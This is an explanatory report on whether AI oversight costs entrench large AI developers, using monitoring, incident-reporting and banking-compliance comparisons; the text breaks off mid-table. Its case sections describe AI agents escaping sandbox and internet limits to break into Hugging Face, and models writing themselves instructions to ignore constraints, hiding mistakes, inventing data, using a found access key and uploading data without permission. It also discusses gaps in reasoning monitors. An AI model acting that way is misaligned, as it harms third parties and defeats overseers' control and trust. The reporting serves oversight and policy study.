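# Safety and monitoring infrastructure as a competitive advantage among AI developers

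## How the cost of oversight can become an advantage

AI developers spend part of their budget on overseeing their models. They test new models for dangerous abilities, look for customers who use models to write malware or commit fraud, and report safety failures to regulators and the public. Most of this work is still voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework for their most capable models in 2025, and noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to require such practices by law.

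A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for a monitoring team, but the same team may cost a start-up more than the rest of its payroll. If customers or the law require such a team, the large company gains some protection from smaller competitors. That protection may be small if start-ups can buy oversight from a vendor, as they usually do with payroll software.

A developer's oversight capacity is the staff, software, data and procedures it uses to monitor misuse, report incidents and evaluate its models. Entrenchment means that established firms become better protected from smaller or newer rivals. The established firms here are mostly frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Diffusion means that oversight capacity spreads to firms that did not build it themselves. Entrenchment and diffusion can happen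 at the same time under the same rule.

### What oversight consumes

Misuse monitoring means detecting and stopping customers' harmful use of a model. Usually a classifier, often itself a small AI model, first scores conversations for signs of misuse. This takes computing power roughly in proportion to traffic. People then investigate what the classifier flags, and they need to know something about fraud, extremism or malware to do it well. The classifier also needs examples of past abuse to learn from. A developer with ten times the users pays something like ten times as much for scanning, but it does not need ten times as many classifiers or usage policies.

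Incident reporting means telling a regulator, other companies or the public about a safety failure or near miss. It needs little computing power, but it does require logs good enough to reconstruct what happened, staff on call, and lawyers who know what each authority requires and how quickly. A developer has to pay for most of this before any incident occurs.

Evaluation, the testing of a model's abilities and behaviour, requires specialists to design the tests and computing power to run them. *AutoformBench* (2026), which measures how well models translate advanced mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, cost $125,606 for 3,069 runs across nine models, or about $14,000 a model. It is not a safety test, but any test that has a model work through long tasks has the same kind of cost. More than half of the money went on tasks at the edge of the models' abilities, which at most one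 of the nine could solve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running SWE-bench Verified, a common test of software repair, had come to cost thousands of dollars for some models, making independent benchmarking too expensive for many academic groups. These sums are small for a company, but they matter for competition because a given test costs the same whether the model goes on to earn $50 million or $30 billion.

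*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra computing for safety has to come from one of the other two. A developer that already rations chips among paying customers may lose more in sales by moving computing to safety than it pays for that computing.

### Fixed costs, and the choice between building and renting

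A fixed cost does not grow with sales, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. In a hypothetical example, building oversight capacity in-house costs $30 million a year for the core team, software and lawyers, plus 0.5% of revenue for work that grows with traffic. A vendor offers an equivalent service for 2% of revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost of building | Cost of renting |
|---|---|---|
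| $30 billion | $180 million (0.6%) | $600 million (2%) |
| $2 billion | $40 million (2%) | $40 million (2%) |
| $500 million | $32.5 million (6.5%) | $10 million (2%) |
| $50 million | $30.25 million (60.5%) | $1 million (2%) |

Renting is cheaper for developers with revenue below $2 billion, the point at which the vendor's extra 1.5% equals $30 million. So with a vendor in the market, every small developer pays 2% of revenue while the largest pays 0.6%. That 1.4-point gap matters in a business with thin margins, but a better product could make up for it.

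If no vendor exists, the $500 million developer pays 6.5% of its revenue and the gap widens to 5.9 points. The $50 million developer pays 60.5%, so it closes, finds investors willing to carry the loss, or goes without oversight. The costs are the same if vendors exist but the law does not accept a rented service. If a regulator lets developers rent the software but requires $5 million of in-house staff to answer for the results, the $500 million developer pays $15 million, or 3%, and the $50 million developer pays $6 million, or 12%. The staff account for $5 million of that $6 million, so a modest requirement about who does the work can cost the smallest firms more than the rest of the rule.

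### Advantages that do not come from the size of the bill

Large developers also see more misuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one conversation in ten million involves a particular kind of attack. A developer that handles a billion conversations a month sees about 100 cases, while one that handles ten million sees about one, which is too few for a useful estimate of how well its classifier works. If the classifier's true detection rate is near 90%, 100 cases are enough to estimate that rate to within about six percentage points. Additional data helps less after that. A developer with 10,000 cases could narrow the margin to about half a point, but that is a much smaller gain than going from one case to 100. The advantage is therefore largest over firms that have hardly any data, and sharing a modest amount of data would remove much of it.

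A firm can benefit from a cost it bears itself if that cost hurts its rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows how this works in a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones that take the price as given. When the small firms' costs go up, they sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. Raising rivals' costs is easier than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up, because profits rise at once and the rivals do not have to leave. The paper's examples include product standards and other government regulations, as well as an industry-wide wage contract that, according to Oliver Williamson's analysis, raised costs more for small labour-intensive firms than for the capital-intensive leaders.

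The strategy pays if it raises the price at which the dominant firm can sell its current output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. Written out, the condition is

ΔMC_F / ΔAC_D > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s)

where ΔMC_F is the rise in the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, and ΔAC_D is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost. The dominant firm's market share is σ, and ε and ε_s measure how strongly customers' demand and the fringe's supply respond to price. Take a share of 60%, ε = 1 and ε_s = 2. The right-hand side is 2.25, so a rule that costs the leader a dollar per unit has to cost the fringe more than $2.25 per unit before the leader comes out ahead.

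In the invented example, the fixed $30 million does not change what it costs a small developer to serve one more customer, so it does not raise the fringe's marginal cost. It helps the leader by driving some small firms out and keeping others from entering, an effect that Salop and Scheffman also describe. A rental fee of 2% of revenue does raise the marginal cost. That fee is about 3.3 times the leader's 0.6%, above the ratio of 2.25 that the leader needs to benefit. A vendor can therefore keep every small developer in business and still leave the leader better off than it was without the rule. This result depends heavily on how strongly demand responds to price. If it responds three times as strongly (ε = 3), the threshold rises to 4.75 and the leader loses money on the rule. A leader that supports a safety rule for sincere reasons profits just as much as one seeking an advantage, so profit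 alone is weak evidence of motive.

In some industries, a fixed cost continues to limit the number of firms as the market grows, even though a bigger market should let more firms cover it. Sutton (1991) explained why in *Sunk costs and market structure*. A sunk cost is an outlay that a firm cannot get back when it leaves the market. Exogenous sunk costs are those whose size a firm must take as given, such as the price of a plant of the minimum efficient size. Endogenous sunk costs are those that firms choose to take on to attract customers, such as advertising and research.

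When fixed costs are exogenous, a common version of the model has N identical firms each earning S/N² before those costs, where S is total spending in the market. Firms enter until S/N² falls to the fixed cost, so a market four times as large holds twice as many firms, and each firm's share shrinks towards zero as the market grows. When costs are endogenous, a larger market makes it worthwhile to spend more on winning customers. Rivals have to match that spending, so the cost of entry rises with the market and the number of firms stops growing. This happens if a firm that outspends every rival by some fixed multiple can count on earning at least a fixed fraction of the market's total sales, a condition restated in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson 2000).

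The evidence for the theory comes from older industries. Sutton studied twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of his predictions in later tests. Ellickson compared American supermarkets, which compete through store size and range bought with sunk investment, with small groceries, which compete mostly on location. The combined share of the four largest supermarket firms stays above 30% however large the city, while the equivalent share for small groceries can fall below 10%.

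Oversight could be either type of cost. A rule that requires specific tests and a report sets an exogenous cost, which soon stops being a barrier to entry in a market growing as fast as AI's. If customers pay more for the developer with the best monitoring, or regulators measure every firm against the best-equipped one, the spending becomes endogenous and market growth no longer makes entry easier.

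Reputation is harder to measure. Buyers cannot easily inspect a developer's monitoring, so they may judge it by its record, and a new firm has no record and cannot rent one. But reputation depends on what outsiders can see. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that chooses how open to be to auditing and how much to reduce harm. The vendor does only what the visible requirement demands. In the paper's numerical example, harm has a 60% chance if the vendor does nothing. When customers find it hard to switch and nobody audits independently, the vendor reduces that chance only to 37%; with easier switching and independent audits, the chance falls to zero. These numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real company. The example does suggest how an established developer might earn a reputation for safety through documentation that a smaller,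 equally careful rival cannot afford to produce. However, in the supply-chain model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition among the firms that build on an AI model generally raises investment in that model's safety.

### How oversight reaches firms that did not build it

Vendors have fixed costs too. If the vendor in the invented example has the same costs as a developer ($30 million plus 0.5% of the revenue it covers) and charges 2% of that revenue, it breaks even only when its clients' combined revenue reaches $2 billion. That would take four developers with $500 million each or forty with $50 million each. A young market may not have that many developers, or they may buy from different vendors, none of which covers enough revenue to break even.

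A shared utility is a service that several competitors own or fund jointly to do a compliance task once for all of them. Ten developers with $500 million in revenue each could split the $30 million and pay 1.1% of revenue apiece, not far above the leader's 0.6%. They would also pool their observations of misuse, which an ordinary vendor might not do. But they would have to agree on rules and trust rivals with information about their customers.

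Free tools directly reduce the fixed cost. If published classifiers and test suites halved it to $15 million, the developer with $500 million in revenue could build for 3.5% of revenue, and the revenue at which building becomes cheaper than renting would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion. Someone would still have to run the tools and pay to keep them current as attackers adapt.

Knowledge also leaks without anyone arranging it, as when staff change jobs or suppliers bring what they learned from one client to the next. *Managing Spillovers* (Senyuta and Žigić, 2012) adds such leaks to Sutton's model. Each firm's product quality is the sum of its own investment and a fraction β of every rival's. Raising quality to a level u costs u^γ, so quality is expensive when γ is high. As the market grows without limit, the number of firms approaches a finite ceiling only if β is below 2/(2 + γ). With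 γ = 2, the value in the paper's worked example, the model gives a ceiling of between two and three firms when nothing leaks. The ceiling rises to about four firms at β = 0.25 and between eight and nine at β = 0.4, and there is no ceiling once β reaches 0.5.

The second part of the paper is less encouraging for small firms. Once firms can pay to protect their knowledge, greater leakage may lead them to do so, and market concentration again has a lower limit. The model concerns product quality in general, so applying it to oversight is an interpretation that assumes "quality" includes skill at catching misuse and that customers value this skill. If that holds, a large developer's decision to publish or hide its detection methods affects how many competitors the market can support. Secrecy can also have a good safety reason, since attackers read what developers publish.

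Lawmakers can also exempt firms below a set level of revenue, spending, users or computing. An exemption spares small firms the expense of compliance but doesn't give them any capacity for oversight, so it limits the entrenchment of large firms without spreading that capacity. The expense itself may also fall, as *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will take over many compliance tasks at low cost.

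### What American firms of different sizes spend

In the invented example, the burden of oversight is a hundred times as heavy for the smallest builder as for the largest. Measured differences across the US economy are far smaller, and sometimes the burden is heavier for larger firms. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) gives the most detailed estimate.

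The three economists started with a US government database of 19,636 tasks that workers in different occupations perform. They searched it for words such as "regulation" and "statute", checked the matches by hand, and kept 829 tasks that involved complying with government rules. They gave each task a score between 0 and 1 and averaged the scores within each occupation. A compliance officer scores 0.343, meaning that on a conservative count about a third of the job is regulatory work. The economists then applied the scores to confidential payroll surveys of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to produce an index of the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for regulatory tasks.

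The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by the narrowest definition and 3.33% by the broadest, which includes tax compliance. The share rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Near the peak, it is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The article published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2026 reports the same two figures. The pattern also holds among firms in the same industry and state, though it is weaker in manufacturing and utilities than in finance or retail.

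Two causes seem to produce the hump. Many US rules exempt small firms or require less of them, so firms take on more duties as they grow. Beyond 500 employees, economies of scale outweigh this effect, and large firms assign compliance to specialists instead of spreading it over many jobs. Trebbi and colleagues also tested whether differences in how inspectors treat small and large firms contributed, and found no evidence that they did.

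For AI, this suggests that mid-sized developers would face the heaviest burden, because they have outgrown the exemptions but not yet reached the scale at which specialists pay for themselves. But the figures describe what firms spent under rules that already favour small ones, and a uniform rule could produce quite different results. They cover only existing firms, so they miss start-ups that never opened because of the rules, and they do not separate out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems. They also leave out bought-in services. This omission looks minor overall, since industry surveys put outside advisers at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but if small firms rely on outsiders more than large ones do, the index understates small firms' burden. A wage bill is also an imperfect yardstick for companies that spend heavily on chips.

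### Proportion, competition and worth

People who argue about safety rules often treat three questions as one, although answering any of them does little to answer the others. The questions are whether oversight costs small firms proportionally more, whether it changes which firms compete, and whether it is worth having anyway.

Proportional cost is the easiest to measure. It takes a cost and a revenue or wage figure for firms of different sizes, and the result depends on what firms can rent and what the law exempts. A heavier proportional burden doesn't necessarily change which firms compete. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* reports that 10²⁶ training operations cost roughly $100 million when American and Californian lawmakers took up that number as a threshold for regulating AI models. A company that can pay for such a training run probably won't stay out of the market over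 $30 million of oversight, but a company that adapts somebody else's model for a few million dollars might.

Showing that oversight changes who competes requires evidence on entry, exit and market share, and some exists for other kinds of regulation. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper which found that the European Union's data-protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to exit. Trebbi and colleagues cite work by Singla linking rising regulatory costs to small firms getting smaller and large ones getting bigger. These findings make entrenchment a serious possibility for AI, but they concern duties other than AI oversight, and neither shows how much of the damage a good vendor market would have prevented.

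Whether oversight is worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevents, which Trebbi and colleagues expressly leave out of their study. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that safety research has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, so competing firms tend to do too little of it. Harm also isn't necessarily proportional to the developer's revenue, since a $50 million company can release a model that helps somebody do far more than $50 million of damage. In the invented example, in-house oversight at that company is a net benefit to society if it prevents more than $30.25 million of expected harm a year, even though it would probably bankrupt the firm. If the company can rent an equally good service, the oversight needs to prevent only more than $1 million of expected harm a year, and the firm survives.

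## Misuse monitoring and incident reporting at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic run their most capable models on computers they control, and customers reach those models over the internet. Every request and answer passes through the company's systems, so the company can inspect both. Developers that let anyone download a model can't inspect requests and answers when people run it on their own computers.

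### From a flagged conversation to a published report

The classifiers score both the customer's prompts and the model's responses, and they may block a response or only flag it. The company then reviews the whole account, because a question that seems alarming by itself may look ordinary beside the customer's other work. Human investigators review the accounts that still look suspicious. They can ban an account and any others that seem to belong to the same people, refer the case to the authorities or another company, and publish their findings.

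Developers screen conversations in stages because real attacks are so rare. In the earlier invented example, a large developer has a billion conversations a month, about 100 of which are attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand would flag 90 attacks and a million innocent conversations. At five minutes each, checking them all would occupy about 520 people full time. If a second, more expensive model reread only the flagged conversations, with the same error rates and independently of the first, it would leave 81 attacks and 1,000 innocent conversations, which one person could read in a little over two weeks.

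The small developer with ten million conversations gets about eleven flags a month, which take less than an hour to read. Reading flags therefore takes about the same time per conversation at either company. The small developer's disadvantage is the fixed cost of the two classifiers and of a reviewer who can tell a fraud ring from a novelist writing about crime. That reviewer would also get little practice, because the small developer would see less than one real attack a month.

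OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a larger operation: a self-described expert community in Israel, a website of copied academic work, and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts, though the campaign seems to have reached few people. The same month, it banned accounts behind romance and investment fraud run from Poipet in Cambodia and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

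In October OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which covered one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Iranian operators had placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, higher than any it had disrupted before, and gave the authorities information on both campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

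Oversight capacity is hard to measure from cases like these. OpenAI described the accounts it banned in August as "a cluster", which could mean five or five hundred. To compare two developers, an outsider would also need to know how many investigators each employs and how much of its computing power it uses for classifiers, and a list of operations caught includes neither. Even staff numbers can mislead when companies reorganise. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The change may have reduced oversight or only moved the work between teams.

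### Whether more users mean better detection

Some safety signals depend on having users. OpenAI has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for points where the user's mood worsened. The models then assess whether ChatGPT caused this by doing something wrong. Conversations with such a turn are about twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's rules for model behaviour. The search looks for model faults rather than misuse, but both kinds of monitoring need user conversations, which a developer without customers doesn't have. The findings also carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists experience with other deployed models, monitoring after release and incident investigations among the inputs to its risk assessments.

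In the October case from Russia, OpenAI had a signal that no other company had. The operators ran a front called the Social Research Center, whose staff in Latin America apparently did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published was original research by those employees. A search of its website for machine-written text would therefore have turned up little. But the operators also used ChatGPT for paperwork, mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI could see those reports. A company with more users will get more lucky breaks of this kind.

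Much of this advantage disappeared once OpenAI published the case. Any developer can now search its own records for the Social Research Center or its invented director, "Mia Clark", in a few minutes. Developers can also share classifiers and written policies, but account histories and full conversations are harder to share because they contain customers' private information. A small developer can therefore learn about old cases from the threat reports with almost no effort, but it has to find new ones itself.

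Developers also get signals from sources other than customers. In March 2026 OpenAI began paying outsiders who report ways to abuse its products (OpenAI, 2026). A small company could run a similar scheme and pay only for useful reports. OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its staff use, AI systems that carry out long programming tasks. According to AI News, an automated monitor has reviewed tens of millions of records of these agents' work and flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes. The records come from employees' use, so another developer could collect as many only by using agents as heavily as OpenAI does.

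### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed an intrusion by OpenAI's models at least three days before OpenAI did. Hugging Face is a much smaller company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, to measure how well several of its models could attack software. It had switched off many of the safeguards that its customers' models run with because it wanted to find the limit of the models' abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

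| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team | Noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | Opened an incident after an outage, made repairs and let the tests resume |
| 11–12 July | OpenAI's agents | Broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
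| 19–20 July | OpenAI | Investigated an alert and traced the intrusion to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told Hugging Face, then the public |
| 28 July | OpenAI | Disclosed that agents had also used four accounts on other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Published their investigations |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it had already reported the incident to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies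 say*.

OpenAI's size did not help it here, because it had not turned on its best monitoring. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had software for reading models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. When it later replayed the records, it concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. The people who handled the outage in early July did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. A start-up with twenty employees might have avoided that mistake, but it probably wouldn't have had the monitoring software.

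OpenAI's repairs were expensive. The company now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in reinforcement-learning training or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also suspended some training, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. That delay may well cost a frontier developer more than the monitoring staff do.

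Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had done it. The scorer did not check this, so they gained nothing from the attack.

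OpenAI set the scope of METR's work, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. That sum is trivial for OpenAI, but for the hypothetical developer with $50 million in revenue it would be 0.8% of annual revenue, before counting its own staff, lawyers and security consultants. The paperwork was also long, with 37 pages in OpenAI's technical report and 91 in the outside report (Fortune, 2026).

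### Customers who get fewer restrictions

When Hugging Face investigated the attack on it, its staff first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending any of the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, but it advised other defenders to have a model ready to run on their own machines before an incident.

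Commercial developers address this problem with vetted access, which means they check who a customer is and then relax some restrictions. OpenAI invites people who defend computer systems to apply to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI, 2026). It had admitted Hugging Face by 21 July, five days after the disclosure. Hugging Face was not a typical applicant, because OpenAI's own models had just hacked it, so its admission is weak evidence of how long others wait or whom OpenAI turns away.

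Verifying users' identities helps because the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Suppose that one in fifty unverified users who ask a model to analyse attack code means harm, but only one in five thousand verified security staff does. A developer that accepts one malicious user per thousand would have to refuse all the unverified users but could serve all the verified staff, even with a classifier no better than its competitors'. The same applies in biology, where a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions.

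A developer's list of verified customers becomes valuable over time. The developer knows which hospitals, banks and security firms it can trust with what, and has a record of how they behaved. A customer who moves to a rival has to be verified again and may have more requests refused until that is done. A new developer without a vetting team must either block legitimate defenders or serve attackers. A shared verification service would remove much of this advantage, because a security firm could prove its identity once and use the result everywhere, although records of past behaviour would be harder to share.

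Open-weight models reduce the value of the list. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, and the model was good enough for reading logs. Defenders will accept vetting if the best commercial models are far better than GLM-5.2 at a task. Otherwise, strict safeguards are a commercial disadvantage, because they send paying customers to a competing model whose maker doesn't monitor them at all.

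### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI had no public rules for deciding when to disclose that a model had misbehaved. This became embarrassing in September 2026, after researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki. The wiki had seen some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leaders had already known for weeks when the researchers made the episode public, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws did not cover such events.

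On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means that a model acts against the intentions or values of the people it is supposed to serve. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI publishes cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which usually involve other companies, take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues decide against disclosure. Legal or security obligations can delay any report.

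OpenAI released six cases with the framework, all from training runs or unreleased research models:

- A model of the Astra family wrote instructions to ignore its normal constraints into the summaries it kept of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looking for company earnings found somebody's exposed access key online and used it. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up.
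- Models uploaded data and an image to public websites without asking the user, in order to get citations or search results.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software store to swap requests and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services, although their instructions were to use only local files.

None of the six cases did as much damage as the Hugging Face breach, and the framework favours disclosure even when it is unclear how much a case matters. But the deadlines apply only after OpenAI's staff have classified a case, and OpenAI was slower to report earlier incidents. OpenAI said it had observed the six cases in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. Either OpenAI discovered that case long after it happened, or its description was imprecise.

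Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards and that he hoped this one would inform shared standards and regulation. Smaller developers could benefit from shared standards, and they already benefit from the reports, which let them check their own models for the same faults at little expense. But they could also lose if a regulator made the largest developer's procedure the norm for everyone. A company with an alignment team and lawyers on call can easily meet a six-day deadline, but this is much harder for a company where the person who would write the report is also running the training.

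The framework also depends on OpenAI's willingness to keep using it. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called such efforts good but insufficient because they rest on companies' goodwill. However, OpenAI plans to use outside auditors in more complex cases, which would make those cases harder to conceal.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework for serious incidents at Anthropic, only a narrower commitment to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protections. Anthropic does report many individual incidents in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew 21 cases from recent Anthropic system cards, including 13 about Mythos Preview alone, and three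 from an OpenAI blog post. In July 2026 Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

METR's list includes only incidents that companies chose to describe in detail, so it does not show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. METR warns that there may be much worse incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. A developer that looks harder and publishes more will seem less safe to a careless reader, and can lose customers as a result. METR has since collected 44 incidents and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If every developer had to accept such investigations,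 reporting incidents honestly would be less of a competitive disadvantage.

### The Frontier Model Forum and antitrust law

Large developers can also share information about threats privately with one another, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement to share information among member firms, but Felstead notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public.

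All six members are large companies. If they exchange warnings about new forms of misuse, each learns from what the other five see, in addition to its own much larger stock of cases. A small developer outside the Forum gets only what the members decide to publish, and perhaps some benefit from the Forum's AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research. The Forum could therefore narrow the gaps between its members while increasing their lead over everyone else. The size of this effect depends on whether members exchange detailed warnings or mostly general advice, and on how quickly either reaches the public. The victim of an incident may also be outside the group. Hugging Face was not on Felstead's list, and for five days after its disclosure it did not know whose models had attacked it.

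Antitrust law restricts the agreements competitors can make with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to run safety tests together would probably fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to stop training when a model shows dangerous abilities is riskier because it limits output, which is a classic form of restraint.

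In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that uncertainty about antitrust law can deter companies even from cooperation that a court would allow. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on which collaborations between competitors were likely to be legally safe. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models already on the market, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be one reason. This explanation is a guess, since both companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

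The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts the sharing of cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law when the purpose is cybersecurity. The exemption seems to cover warnings about hackers who use a model to break into banks, but it fits warnings about propaganda campaigns or suspicious biology questions less well. Felstead recommends an explicit exemption for the risks of frontier models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to protect a joint pause.

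Without new legislation, developers can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Felstead considers this more onerous than general guidelines, and it would be especially hard on small companies. Six large companies can split the legal bill for one request, but start-ups that wanted to pool their misuse warnings would have to pay antitrust lawyers before sharing anything. New guidelines with an explicit safe harbour for safety work would spare the start-ups most of that expense.

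## Anti-money-laundering rules and small banks in the United States

US law has long required banks to check who their customers are, monitor how they use the service and report activity that looks criminal. OpenAI and Anthropic do much the same, mostly by choice. The law covers credit unions with a handful of employees as well as JPMorgan, so banking offers decades of evidence on how a monitoring rule affects firms of different sizes.

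### What the Bank Secrecy Act requires

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 and strengthened it with the USA PATRIOT Act after the September 2001 attacks. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, administers the law. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes what banks have to do and what it costs them.

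When someone opens an account, the bank must verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must also find out who ultimately owns or controls it (its "beneficial owners"). The bank then asks what the account is for and gives it a risk rating, which determines how closely staff monitor it. These checks are called customer due diligence.

A bank monitors transactions and must file a suspicious activity report on one of $5,000 or more if it suspects that the money comes from crime or can find no lawful reason for the payment. It must also report nearly every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it seems suspicious. Banks filed about 1.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2019, and FinCEN keeps them in a database that many police forces and prosecutors can search.

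Every bank also needs a compliance programme that includes written internal controls, independent testing, staff training and a named officer. Smaller duties include keeping records of wire transfers and searching customer files for names on lists from FinCEN, which sent out 28 lists in 2018. Federal examiners generally visit every 12 to 18 months. In fiscal years 2015 to 2018, they cited about 23% of banks each year for violations.

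### What 11 banks spent in 2018

GAO visited 11 banks and credit unions (customer-owned banks) and estimated what each had spent complying with the Act in 2018, based on working hours, salaries, software fees and vendors' bills. It chose institutions of different sizes and types, so they are not a representative sample. Operating expenses in the table include salaries, buildings and legal fees but not the interest a bank pays to depositors.

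| Institution | Total assets | Cost of compliance | Share of operating expenses | Suspicious activity reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small credit union B | $50 million or less | $14,339 | 2.0% | 1 |
| Small credit union A | $50 million or less | $16,163 | 1.8% | 3 |
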